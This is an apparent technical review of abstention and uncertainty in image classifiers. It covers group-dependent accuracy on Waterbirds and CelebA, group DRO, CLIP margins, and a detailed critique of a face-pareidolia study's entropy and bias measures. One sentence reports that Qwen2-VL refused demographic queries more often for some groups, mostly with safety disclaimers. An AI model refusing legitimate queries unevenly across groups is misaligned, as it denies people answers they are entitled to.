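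A group that starts with more errors might lag behind for that reason alone, so Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a reference that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold but spreads them across groups at random. For example, if a threshold keeps 80% of all right answers and 30% of all wrong ones, the reference keeps those percentages in every group. A group with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones would keep 48 and 12, and its accuracy would rise from 60% to 80%. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this reference in the worst group.

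### The margin-distribution argument

To explain these results, Jones and colleagues define an answer's margin as its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. They measure confidence as ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the chosen answer. This is 0 when p is 0.5, 1 when p is 0.88 and 2 when p is 0.98. A threshold τ removes every margin between −τ and τ, which leaves the right answers above τ and the wrong ones below −τ. The accuracy of the remaining answers is

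A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

where F(x) is the share of margins at or below x.

Suppose three groups have margins that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 but different centres.

| Centre of the group's margins | Accuracy without a threshold | Accuracy at τ = 1 | Accuracy at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 77% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 23% |

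The threshold removes the middle of each curve and leaves the two tails. Raising it increases accuracy on the remaining images if the curve's centre is above zero and reduces it if the centre is below zero. The third group also gets fewer answers, with 33% coverage at τ = 1 compared with 52% for the first group. If the first group supplied 95% of the images and the third supplied 5%, overall accuracy would still rise from 82% to 94% and then 98% as the threshold increased.

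Jones and colleagues prove a general version for symmetric, left-log-concave margin distributions, which include bell curves and some two-peaked curves. In these distributions, raising the threshold steadily increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and steadily decreases it if accuracy starts below. This fits the worst group in CelebA. It does not explain Waterbirds or the X-rays, where the worst group's accuracy starts above 50% but its margins are skewed to the left, with a long tail of confident errors.

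They also show why it is hard to match the random reference. A threshold just above zero removes borderline answers, which are right about as often as wrong. When every group starts above 50% accuracy, a classifier can match the reference at all thresholds only if the worst group's share of borderline answers is at least as large as its share of errors. If the worst group makes up 5% of the images and has an error rate of 40%, compared with 3% for the rest, it accounts for 41% of all errors, so it would also have to account for at least 41% of the borderline answers. This is unlikely when the classifier relies on a shortcut, because many of the group's errors are then far from borderline.

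### Training for equal accuracy

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the highest loss of any group instead of the average loss over all images. It requires group labels during training but not afterwards. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO made no difference on CelebA with ordinary settings, because the network could already fit every training image and no group had a high training loss. They then added a strong penalty on large weights, which prevented a perfect fit. With this penalty, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, compared with 21.3% and 37.8% for standard training with the same penalty. Average accuracy changed by less than three points.

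Jones and colleagues applied their softmax threshold to networks trained with group DRO. Worst-group accuracy now rose consistently as coverage fell, at a rate comparable to the random reference, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. The worst group's margins also became much more like the average, although the training did not directly optimize for this.

This suggests that the main fault was in what the networks had learned. The researchers had also tried a different score on the standard networks, based on how much the output varied when they switched off random parts of the network, but the disparities remained. Retraining removed most of them without changing the score's formula. But two scores are too few to show that no score could have helped.

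Group labels are often unavailable, so later work has looked for methods that need fewer of them. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) retrains only a network's final layer on held-out images, so only those images need group labels. It attributes the gains mainly to a better balance of groups in those images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally made stronger corrections than a method of this kind. On one artificial dataset, group DRO corrected about half of the minority errors but also lowered confidence, so developers who use it should choose the abstention threshold again after retraining. Both methods need some minority images. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) removes all such images from the Waterbirds training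 set and notes that this breaks the assumptions of most of the methods it compares.

### Vision-language models

The networks that Jones and colleagues tested had learned their shortcuts from the benchmark's own training images. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) instead tested two CLIP models and a related model, SigLIP, on Waterbirds without further training. They tried two sets of candidate texts. One named only the two classes, "waterbird" and "landbird". The other named 200 bird species, whose scores they combined into the two classes. The models abstained when the difference between the two class logits was small. Here are the error rates at target coverages of 90%, 80% and 70%.

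| Model and candidate texts | Worst-group error (%) | Overall error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, two classes | 57.2, 58.9, 60.8 | 27.9, 26.0, 24.6 |
| LAION CLIP, two classes | 73.0, 76.7, 78.6 | 37.2, 36.2, 34.7 |
| SigLIP, two classes | 51.2, 52.3, 52.7 | 14.6, 12.2, 10.3 |
| OpenAI CLIP, species | 30.6, 28.1, 24.0 | 12.6, 9.8, 6.9 |
| LAION CLIP, species | 30.0, 25.7, 21.4 | 10.0, 7.3, 5.0 |
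| SigLIP, species | 6.7, 5.3, 3.5 | 2.8, 1.5, 0.7 |

Abstention reduced overall error in every row. It increased worst-group error in the three rows where that error was above 50% and reduced it in the other three, as the theorem would predict if the margins were roughly symmetric. Better candidate texts therefore changed the effect of abstention without retraining. Even so, at 80% coverage with species names, OpenAI CLIP's worst-group error was 28.1%, compared with 22.7% for the random reference.

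NICO++ contains photographs of 60 object categories in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. On this dataset, the models' worst-group error fell sharply as coverage decreased, and it was not clearly above the reference. So the pattern on Waterbirds does not hold for every set of groups.

To test the role of the background, they pasted each Waterbirds test bird onto other backgrounds, keeping its position and size fixed. With species names, switching between land and water changed OpenAI CLIP's margin 1.67 times as much as switching to another background of the same type. The ratio was 1.56 for LAION CLIP and 1.39 for SigLIP. Pasting artefacts limit what this shows about natural photographs, but it is good evidence that the background affects the confidence score as well as the answer.

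Sahoo and colleagues then tested the largest logit as a replacement for the margin score. At 80% target coverage with species names, models using the margin score answered images from the least-covered group 13 to 22 percentage points less often than images overall. Using the largest logit reduced this gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised overall error by about 2 points. On NICO++, the same change raised worst-group error by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and for OpenAI CLIP it was no better than adding random noise to the original score. Noise is a useful comparison because a completely random score would give every group equal coverage without helping to identify correct answers.

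Using a more accurate model does not reliably reduce unequal coverage either. The larger of two OpenAI CLIP models was more accurate with species names than the smaller one (95.0% versus 84.5%), but it had a wider coverage gap (31.8 versus 13.3 points). With the LAION models, the larger version had the smaller gap.

Unequal coverage can be harmful even when the remaining answers are accurate. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that predictive uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so a system that abstains on high entropy passes more of these groups' cases to people. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition* (Lechuga López, 2026) reports that selective prediction could substantially reduce performance on intensive-care data. The models were often uncertain about correct predictions and confident in wrong ones,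 particularly for under-represented conditions.

Generative VLMs can also show group differences, but these are harder to interpret. *SpurLens* (2025) found that all the models it tested on Waterbirds relied on spurious cues to some extent, though the artificial images may have caused some of the errors. In *VISTA* (2026), Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of demographic queries about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people. Most of its refusals contained safety disclaimers, which suggests they reflect a learned policy more than uncertainty about the image.

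### Shortcut images and ambiguous images

A clear photograph of a duck in a forest is unambiguous. Someone who knows birds can identify the duck, so the ideal prediction is a confident "waterbird". The ideal prediction for the outlet is divided among labels, because people disagree about what they see. More training images of ducks in forests could correct a model's prediction for the duck, but more images of outlets could at best train a model to predict how people's judgments split.

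A single entropy value cannot distinguish the two cases. If the duck adds 3 to the sum and the forest subtracts 3, the classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5, as it should for an image on which people split evenly. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) divides a selective classifier's shortfall into several parts, including noise that no model could remove and errors in how the score ranks answers. True ambiguity contributes to the noise, while a shortcut that gives wrong answers higher confidence than right ones contributes to the ranking error.

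Disagreement within an ensemble sometimes reveals that its networks have learned a shortcut. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained ensembles of three networks to sort the digits 1 to 9 into three classes, and in some training sets they coloured the images according to class. They showed the networks uncoloured zeros, which belonged to none of the classes. When at least 95% of the training images had the colour cue, each network was nearly certain of its answer, but the networks usually disagreed with each other. Mutual information was therefore close to its maximum and the aleatoric term was close to zero. Truly ambiguous data should instead raise the aleatoric term.

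However, zeros have no right answer in this task, so the experiment does not show that disagreement would identify a minority group's errors. When the cue was a single coloured pixel in every training image, the disagreement also partly disappeared later in training. The researchers acknowledge that if every network learns the same shortcut, the networks will not disagree about it, so mutual information would not reveal it.

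## Faces seen in objects: entropy against wrong Human answers

In *When Visual Evidence is Ambiguous* (March 2026, revised July), Chen, Soydaner and Saunders showed six vision models photographs of objects that look like faces, and compared the average entropy of each model's answers with how often it wrongly answered Human. They later rewrote the study as *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026), which adds control images without the face-like pattern. Their main claim is that uncertainty and bias are decoupled, so low entropy does not show whether an answer is safe. How well the results support this depends on the photographs and their labels, and even more on how the researchers calculated entropy for models that work in very different ways.

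### The photographs and their labels

The photographs come from FacesInThings, a dataset that Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Seeing Faces in Things*. They searched LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned images from the web, using phrases such as "pareidolia" and "accidental faces". MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where Hamilton works, reports in *AI pareidolia* that the search produced about 20,000 candidates. The team removed pictures with real human or animal faces and ended up with about 5,000.

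An annotator drew a box around each illusory face and answered questions about it, including how hard it was to spot, whether it arose by accident or design, and what it most resembled. The options for the last question were a human baby, child, adult or older person, an alien, an animal, a cartoon, a robot, or something else. Chen and colleagues reduced these to Human, Animal, Cartoon, Alien and Other. Of the 4,522 face-like regions with a usable label, 1,114 are Human and 3,408 are in the other four categories. None of the regions shows a real person, so the Human label means only that the pattern looks like a human face.

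According to MIT CSAIL, Hamilton's mother did nearly all of this labelling. Hamilton and colleagues checked her work for errors but acknowledge that the labels give a biased view from a single perspective. FacesInThings has no equivalent of the roughly 50 votes per image in CIFAR-10H, so it cannot show whether a model's entropy follows human disagreement. People probably do disagree about these images, since *The strength of face pareidolia varies across images* (Villani and Maiello, 2026) reports that the strength also varies across individuals. If the annotator labelled the outlet Cartoon but 40 people in 100 would have called it Human, a model that answers Human has still made an over-call by this study's count.

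Not all the photographs are ambiguous, either. The annotator judged only 47% of the faces to be accidental. A mug with a smile painted on it is a fairly clear case of a cartoon face, so low entropy would be appropriate for it.

The way Hamilton and colleagues found the photographs may also have skewed the comparison between models. They used CLIP retrieval, which finds images whose CLIP vectors are close to that of a given phrase, so the candidates were pictures that a CLIP model associated with text about faces. Two of the six models that Chen and colleagues tested are CLIP models, and a third, LLaVA-1.5, uses a CLIP network to extract image features. The selection could have raised the rate of Human answers in all three, though it is unclear by how much.

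### What a face detector finds in them

Hamilton and colleagues built the dataset to test whether a human face detector also responds to illusory faces. They used RetinaFace, which draws boxes around faces and gives each box a confidence score. They tested two versions, one based on MobileNet and the other on ResNet50, both trained on WIDER FACE, which has 393,703 human faces in 32,203 photographs. They then trained each version further on other kinds of face. They report average precision, which combines the share of faces a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct, across all confidence thresholds.

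| Further training | MobileNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces (as a control) | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

The original detectors missed most of the illusory faces, even at relaxed thresholds. Training on animal faces helped considerably. In ResNet50, it closed 50% of the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on illusory faces, but in MobileNet it closed only 29%. Hamilton and colleagues say it closed about half the gap, which is true of ResNet50 but not of MobileNet.

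Lowering RetinaFace's threshold did not reveal many more faces; that took different training data. A detector trained only on human faces makes few over-calls on these photographs because it is insensitive to most of the patterns in them, not because its threshold is high.

The same study models which random patterns look like faces. Its simpler version for features assumes that a face has four parts (two eyes, a nose and a mouth), each with its own region of the image. Features of each type appear at random, at an average rate of λ per region. A region fits the template if it contains exactly one feature of the right type, which has probability λe^(−λ), and none of the other three types, which has probability e^(−3λ). Multiplying these and requiring a fit in all four regions gives

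P(face) = λ⁴ e^(−16λ)

This is highest at λ = 1/4. At a lower rate, some part of the face is usually missing, and at a higher rate, extra features spoil the pattern. The researchers checked the general prediction by asking 14 people to count the faces in images of random noise. People reported the most faces at medium complexity, as did the further-trained detectors. FacesInThings doesn't cover this whole range, because the team kept only pictures in which somebody saw a face. An engineer therefore can't use an over-call rate measured on it to estimate how often a model would detect people in ordinary walls and clouds.

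### Six models and two scores

Chen and colleagues obtained answers from the six models in five ways:

- ViT is an image classifier trained on ImageNet, whose categories do not match the five used here. The researchers used its outputs as a feature vector for each region, then averaged the vectors with the same label to make a prototype for each category. ViT's answer is the category whose prototype has the highest cosine similarity to the region.
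- Two CLIP models, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14, choose the category text that best matches the region.
- LLaVA-1.5 receives the region with a written instruction and replies with the name of one category.
- YOLOv8 is a general object detector. If it detects a person, this counts as a Human answer.
- RetinaFace detects only faces, and any detection counts as Human.

The researchers summarize each model with two numbers. The first, RAI, is the average entropy of its predictive distributions over N regions:

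RAI = (1/N) Σ H(pᵢ)

The second is the False Bias Score, the share of regions with a non-Human label that the model calls Human:

False Bias Score = (non-Human regions answered Human) / (all non-Human regions)

The False Bias Score depends only on the answers a model chooses, while RAI depends on all the model's probabilities but not on which category is most probable.

### The claim that uncertainty and bias are decoupled

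The study presents the entropies only in a chart, but the overall pattern is clear.

| Model | Average entropy | Over-calls |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | High | Few |
| CLIP | Intermediate | Many |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Near zero | The most: 73% of non-Human regions in the July version |
| YOLOv8 and RetinaFace | Near zero | Few |

Entropy does not track bias across these models. LLaVA and the detectors have almost the same average entropy but very different over-call rates. ViT has few over-calls, as the detectors do, yet their entropies are at opposite ends of the scale. Low uncertainty can therefore mean either that a model does not respond to a misleading pattern or that it confidently classifies the pattern as a person. A rule that accepted or rejected models by an entropy threshold would treat LLaVA and the detectors alike.

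This argument doesn't depend on precise measurements. The gap between 73% and a few percent is far too large to come from sampling error in 3,408 regions, and even a rough estimate of entropy could distinguish values near zero from values near the maximum. The argument also doesn't depend on any particular relationship between the two scores, such as a linear one. But it does depend on entropy measuring the same property in all six models, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does.

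### Where the entropies came from

LLaVA's near-zero entropy came from how Chen and colleagues recorded its answers. They acknowledge that they parsed a one-word reply instead of using the model's probabilities. If the reply is "human", the parser puts all the probability on Human, so the entropy is zero.

That word does not show how probable LLaVA found each category. Suppose it gave Human a probability of 0.35, Cartoon 0.30, Animal 0.15, and Alien and Other 0.10 each. The entropy would be 1.47 nats, not far below the maximum of 1.61. A model that always writes its most probable word would still reply "human", and the parser would record an entropy of zero, just as it would if Human had a probability of 0.99. In the paper's later version, the prompt also includes an instruction to choose the single best category if uncertain, so a one-word reply cannot express doubt. LLaVA may well have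 been confident when it called these objects Human, but the parsed answers are not evidence of that.

RetinaFace's entropy is zero for a different reason. It can give only one of the five answers, Human, so its entropy would be zero even if every detection were wrong. RetinaFace also produces a confidence for each box, which could measure its uncertainty about whether a face is present. A box with a confidence of 0.6, for example, would have an entropy of 0.67 nats over "face" and "no face". The five-category entropy doesn't include this uncertainty. When RetinaFace detects nothing, it produces no distribution over the five categories, so a missing detection should not be counted as a confident answer.

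Unlike CLIP and LLaVA, ViT had information about how the annotator divided faces among the categories, because its prototypes were averages of regions she had labelled. CLIP and LLaVA relied on what they had learned about words such as "cartoon" and "alien". In the later version, Chen and colleagues exclude each region from the prototypes used to classify it, so that no region can match itself, but the prototypes still reflect the same person's judgments about thousands of similar regions. ViT's low over-call rate is therefore partly the result of learning from the labels that define an over-call, and comparing it with CLIP's rate does not isolate the effect of training with language.

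### Score scaling

For ViT and CLIP, the entropy depends on the constant that multiplies the cosine similarities before the softmax, which for CLIP is normally about 100. Chen and colleagues do not state the scale or temperature they used for either model. (Temperature is the inverse of scale, so a lower temperature produces a sharper distribution.)

The choice can determine the result, for example when a region has a similarity of 0.26 to Human and 0.24 to each of the other four categories.

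| Scale | Probability of Human | Entropy (nats) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.61 | Human |
| 50 | 0.40 | 1.50 | Human |
| 100 | 0.65 | 1.14 | Human |
| 200 | 0.93 | 0.34 | Human |
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.07 | Human |

The image, the model and the answer are the same in every row, but the entropy ranges from nearly the maximum to nearly zero. The False Bias Score stays the same because multiplying the similarities by a positive number doesn't change which one is highest.

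At a scale of 1, the distribution is spread out for any image. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the most decisive result is 1 for the chosen category and −1 for the other four. Even then, the chosen category gets a probability of only 0.65, and the entropy is 1.14 nats, or 71% of the maximum. Real similarities are much closer together, particularly for ViT, because each prototype averages hundreds of varied objects and the averages are likely to resemble each other. The study doesn't give enough information to tell which scales the researchers used, but if they used CLIP's normal scale for CLIP and no scaling for ViT, that difference alone could explain why ViT appeared more uncertain.

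Scaling also weakens the decoupling claim more generally. Changing one scaling constant can give a single CLIP model any average entropy between zero and almost 1.61 without changing its over-call rate. On a chart of entropy against over-calls, these versions of the model would form a horizontal line. The line would result from the softmax, not from how CLIP interprets faces, though it would look like strong evidence that entropy and over-calls are unrelated.

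Comparisons within one model are safer, but not completely independent of scale. Consider two regions that a model calls Human, with these similarities:

| Region | Human | Cartoon | Each other category | Entropy at scale 100 | Entropy at scale 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

At a scale of 100, region B is more uncertain because four alternatives share the remaining probability. At 300, region A is more uncertain because one alternative scores almost as high as the top answer. A system that abstained on the more uncertain region would reject B at 100 and A at 300. Researchers who report entropy need to report the scale too, even if they study only one model.

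### Two ways to count over-calls

The False Bias Score divides the number of wrong Human answers by the number of all non-Human regions, including those where a detector did not respond. Dividing by the number of Human answers instead would give the probability that a Human answer is wrong. The two rates can differ greatly for a model that rarely answers Human.

RetinaFace is the most extreme case. In the later version of the study, it responded to 51 of the 4,522 labelled regions. The annotator labelled 28 of these Human and the other 23 something else. Its unconditional over-call rate is therefore 0.7% (23 of 3,408), while its conditional rate is 45% (23 of 51). All of these answers have zero entropy.

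The same version gives the share of Human answers in each labelled category, so both rates can be calculated for all six models.

| Model | Non-Human regions called Human | Human answers that are over-calls | Human-labelled regions not called Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaFace | 0.7% | 45% | 97% |
| ViT | 4.6% | 47% | 84% |
| YOLOv8 | 7.3% | 64% | 88% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 14.9% | 63% | 73% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 44.7% | 67% | 32% |
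| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.1% | 70% | 28% |

LLaVA's unconditional rate is 56% here, compared with 73% in July. Such rates depend heavily on the wording of the categories, but the difference between models remains large, with LLaVA's rate about 80 times RetinaFace's. The conditional rates are much closer together, from 45% to 70%. Because 75% of the labelled regions are non-Human, 75% of a model's Human answers would be wrong if it gave them at random. LLaVA is only slightly better than that, and even RetinaFace's Human answers are wrong nearly half the time.

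Which rate matters depends on the application. If a camera sounds an alarm when it detects a person, the unconditional rate predicts how many face-like objects will set it off. Someone responding to an alarm needs the conditional rate, which also depends on how many real people pass the camera. FacesInThings contains no real people, so all 51 of RetinaFace's responses are false alarms if the question is whether a person is present. The 45% applies only to whether the pattern looks human.

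RetinaFace's few responses carry some information about resemblance. It responded to 2.5% of the regions labelled Human and 0.7% of the rest, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. It also responded to 1.5% of the faces that the annotator found easy to spot, compared with 0.2% of those she found hard. But its low False Bias Score mostly reflects how rarely it responded at all.

The last column of the table shows errors that the False Bias Score leaves out. The score counts only non-Human regions classified as Human, so a model that classified every region as Cartoon would have a perfect score of zero despite the strongest possible directional bias. ViT classified only 16% of the Human-labelled regions as Human. It also assigned 85% of all regions to one of the four kinds of face, so most of the regions it did not classify as Human went to Animal, Cartoon or Alien rather than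 Other. Its errors may lean towards one of these three. A low False Bias Score shows only that a model has little bias towards Human, and the model may still be biased towards another class.

Only one person annotated the regions, so some wrong Human answers are debatable, but this is unlikely to account for most of LLaVA's. If LLaVA answered Human mainly when a region could reasonably be seen as human, it should do so much more often on regions the annotator labelled Human. It answered Human on 72% of those regions and 56% of the rest. This 16-point difference suggests that LLaVA's answer is only weakly related to whether a face looks human to her.

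### What the comparison can support

One clear exception is enough to refute the general rule that low entropy means a safe answer. A single model, with entropy always computed the same way, would be an exception if many of its low-entropy answers were wrong. This would hold even if an entropy of 0.4 meant different things in CLIP and ViT.

LLaVA is such an exception, but only for systems that calculate entropy from parsed answers. A developer who did this would record almost no uncertainty even though the model called 73% of the non-Human regions Human. The score would be useless for abstention, because every parsed answer has the same entropy and any threshold would accept all of them or none. This is a good reason not to use parsed answers to measure uncertainty. Researchers would need the probabilities LLaVA gave to the category names to show that the model itself was confident.

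CLIP would provide a fairer test, because it learns its scale during training and its probabilities do not depend on a parser. The researchers could fix the scale, select the regions where CLIP has the lowest entropy, and count the wrong Human answers among them. The two averages in the study cannot replace this test. Two models could each answer Human on 30 of 100 non-Human regions, with an average entropy of 0.70 nats, and still differ in how many of those errors occur at low entropy.

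| | Entropy of the 30 over-calls | Entropy of the other 70 answers | Effect of rejecting entropies above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1.40 | 0.40 | Removes every over-call and keeps the rest |
| Second model | 0.10 | 0.96 | Keeps every over-call and removes the rest |

These models have the same RAI and the same False Bias Score, but entropy is an excellent warning of over-calls in the first and misleading in the second. Abstention depends on whether uncertainty and bias are related within a model, and averages over all its images cannot show this.

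To compare entropy across model families, every model would have to choose from the same answers, and the entropies would have to come from probabilities instead of parsed words. The entropy scales would also have to be made comparable, for example by adjusting each model until its confidence matched its accuracy on the same held-out regions. ViT might then no longer be the most uncertain model, or LLaVA the least. The study therefore gives good evidence that these models call the same illusory faces Human at very different rates, but it does not establish how uncertain they are relative to each other.

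## Faces removed from the image: does the answer change?

A high over-call rate does not show that face-like patterns caused the over-calls. A model that answers Human for 60 outlets in 100 might also answer Human for 60 blank walls in 100, in which case the outlets' "eyes" and "mouth" would not explain its answers. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave their models control inputs, versions of each image without the face-like pattern. In the main text of *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, these controls replace entropy, and the study no longer reports RAI or any other uncertainty score. The researchers do not explain the change there or in the supplement. They may have doubted entropies calculated from LLaVA's one-word answers, but this is a guess.

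### Three controls and three wordings

The test uses 400 photographs in which the annotator labelled the face-like region as something other than Human. Each region has three controls:

- A background crop, which is a square from elsewhere in the same photograph that overlaps no labelled face. The researchers skipped 99 photographs that had no room for one.
- A shuffled version, made by cutting the region into 64 tiles and rearranging them. This keeps the colours and fine texture but breaks up the eyes and mouth.
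- A plain patch of the region's average colour.

The models include LLaVA-1.5, ViT and both CLIP models from the earlier versions, along with two more generative VLMs, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. The researchers asked about each image using three wordings. "Names only" lists the five categories. "Definitions" explains them, for example Human as "a human face" and Other as "none of the above". "Face hint" adds that the crop may contain a face-like pattern and widens Human to include human-like face patterns. CLIP receives matching category texts but not the added hint.

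For each model, wording and control, Chen and colleagues calculate pareidolic selectivity:

Δ = (Human rate on the regions) − (Human rate on the controls)

The Human rate is the percentage of images that the model labels Human. A large positive Δ means the model labels images Human much more often when the face-like pattern is present. If Δ is near zero, the over-call rate on the regions is no higher than the rate without the pattern.

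To estimate the sampling error, the researchers drew 400 photographs at random from the original 400, allowing repeats and keeping each region with its own control, and recalculated Δ. They did this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. These intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of photographs but not from the choice of wording, which mattered more.

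### Similar over-call rates, different causes

Here are the Human rates with definitions. ViT has no wording, because it compares each image with averages of labelled regions.

| Model | Region | Background | Shuffled | Average colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100.0% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% |
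| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| ViT | 5.0% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 0.5% |

LLaVA and Qwen2-VL have similar over-call rates on the face-like regions, but they differ on the controls. LLaVA's selectivity against backgrounds is 46.8 points (interval 41.2 to 52.2), so most of its over-calls depend on something in the face-like region. Shuffling the parts of the region reduces LLaVA's Human rate from 59% to 25%, so their arrangement matters too. This is close to pareidolia, although LLaVA still picks the wrong kind of face by the annotator's standard.

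Qwen2-VL's selectivity against backgrounds is −0.2 points, with an interval of −7.2 to 7.0. It also answered Human for every colour patch, even though the forced choice included Other, which was correct. Its answers still depend partly on the image. Across all the labelled regions in the dataset, it answered Human for 75% of those the annotator labelled Human and 51% of the rest. A reasonable interpretation is that Human is its default answer under this wording and that visible detail sometimes leads it to choose another category.

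SmolVLM rarely answers Human, but its few over-calls are selective (a 4.5-point difference from backgrounds, with an interval of 2.5 to 6.8). When Chen and colleagues tested the generative models on 400 photographs of real people, SmolVLM called 93% of them Human with definitions, so its low rate does not come from an inability to recognize faces. LLaVA and Qwen2-VL called all of them Human, so a test on real faces alone would not have shown the difference between those two models.

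The controls also change how to interpret models with few over-calls. ViT answered Human slightly less often on the regions than on the backgrounds. YOLOv8 detected a person in 6.25% of the regions and 6.5% of the backgrounds, so its few detections in the regions show no sign of depending on the face-like pattern. Some background crops might have contained real people, but excluding the 26 in which YOLOv8 detected someone changed no model's background rate by more than 1.7 percentage points.

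### Qwen2-VL without an image

Chen and colleagues next gave Qwen2-VL the prompt with definitions and no image. Its output was still Human, and remained so after they moved Human from first to last in the list. When the prompt gave only the category names, the output was the last category listed, which was Other in the original order and Human after the move. This probably explains why Qwen2-VL labelled none of the colour patches Human with names only and all of them Human with definitions.

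When asked to describe the missing image, Qwen2-VL wrote that a person was standing in a room with a white wall and a window. In a separate test, it described a person in all 20 colour patches, using only four different sentences and never mentioning the colour. LLaVA described the same patches as walls, and SmolVLM described them as solid colours. Qwen2-VL seems to treat a featureless patch as it treats a missing image. The no-image results come from only one model, and each is a single answer because the researchers always took the most probable next token.

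### Why CLIP calls shuffled regions Human

The smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, labeled 86% of the shuffled regions Human but only 71% of a sample of real faces. Tile edges are not needed to produce the high rate. When Chen and colleagues instead blurred the regions or scrambled them without leaving edges, the model labeled 84% of the blurred regions and 96% of the scrambled ones Human.

The category texts explain this result better. CLIP has to choose one of them, and it assigned almost none of the shuffled regions to "none of the above", which describes nothing that an image could show. The other four texts all describe faces, and "a face" is closest to the Human text in CLIP's text space. In the smaller model, its cosine similarity is 0.946 with the Human text and 0.917 with the Animal text.

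The researchers then wrote four texts for each category and averaged their vectors. The "Other" category now had concrete descriptions, such as household objects without a face.

| Model and category texts | Region | Shuffled | Average colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, definitions | 18.8% | 86.0% | 31.0% |
| ViT-B/32, four texts per category | 36.2% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/14, definitions | 43.8% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
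| ViT-L/14, four texts per category | 35.5% | 19.8% | 0.0% |

This reverses the pattern. For the smaller model, selectivity against shuffled regions rises from −67 to +14 points. Describing Other as "not a face" did not have this effect. With that text, the smaller model labelled 86% of colour patches from the whole dataset as Human, compared with 30% for "none of the above". The phrase "not a face" still contains the word "face", and CLIP apparently makes little use of the "not".

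The four-text version changes the description of Other, but its Human texts also mention face illusions and human-like patterns in objects. This may be why the smaller model's rate of Human answers on intact regions nearly doubled. So although about 60% of the shuffled regions moved to Other, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of describing Other concretely. With the same texts, the larger CLIP model still answered Human for 58% of the scrambled regions without tile edges, compared with 35.5% of the intact ones.

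### Wording and the claim of a fixed bias

Earlier versions of the study interpreted over-calls as a property of the models. Chen and colleagues suggested that training on images and text creates a strong concept of a human face that weak evidence easily activates, and that this concept is strongest in LLaVA. However, the Human rates on the same 400 regions vary too much with wording to support a fixed ranking.

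| Model | Names only | Definitions | Face hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 11.0% | 59.0% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 8.8% | 51.2% | 80.5% |
| SmolVLM | 4.0% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 22.5% | 18.8% | 7.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 58.8% | 43.8% | 16.5% |

LLaVA makes fewer over-calls than either CLIP model with names only, but far more than both with the face hint. The larger CLIP model makes more over-calls than the smaller one under all three wordings, although the two are almost equal with four texts per category. This does not support the conclusion in an earlier version that a larger CLIP model reduces the bias.

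LLaVA's selectivity also depends on the wording. With the face hint, it answered Human for nearly every background and for every shuffled region and colour patch. With names only, it answered Human more often for backgrounds (16.8%) than for regions (11.0%). Only the wording with definitions produced the strong response to face-like patterns described above, so an evaluator who tried only one wording could have reached any of three conclusions about LLaVA.

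Part of the change is legitimate, because the wordings differ in what counts as Human. A model that reads "human" literally should answer Other for an outlet. Once the category includes any human-like face pattern, the answer Human is easier to defend. The annotator's label stays the same, so the test counts Human as an over-call under both wordings.

However, the wording seems to shift LLaVA's answers systematically rather than at random. Of the 3,408 non-Human regions in the dataset, LLaVA labeled 1,912 Human when given definitions. With the face hint, it labeled all of these Human again, plus another 1,409, leaving only 87. If those 87 had been a random selection, about 49 would have come from the 1,912. LLaVA seems to rank the regions by how human they look, and the wording determines how far down the ranking it still answers Human.

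The rate also depends on the model. SmolVLM's stays between 4% and 6% under every wording, while LLaVA's varies by 85 points. LLaVA can reasonably be said to over-call Human far more than SmolVLM does when both receive the same definitions, but neither model should be given a single bias score without stating the question.

### Entropy on the control inputs

Chen and colleagues recorded only the category each model chose, so the new results don't show whether any model was less certain after the face was removed.

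Token probabilities could show whether an entropy threshold would catch Qwen2-VL's 400 wrong answers on the colour patches. The threshold could reject all of them if Human was only narrowly ahead of the other categories, but it would accept them if the model was nearly certain.

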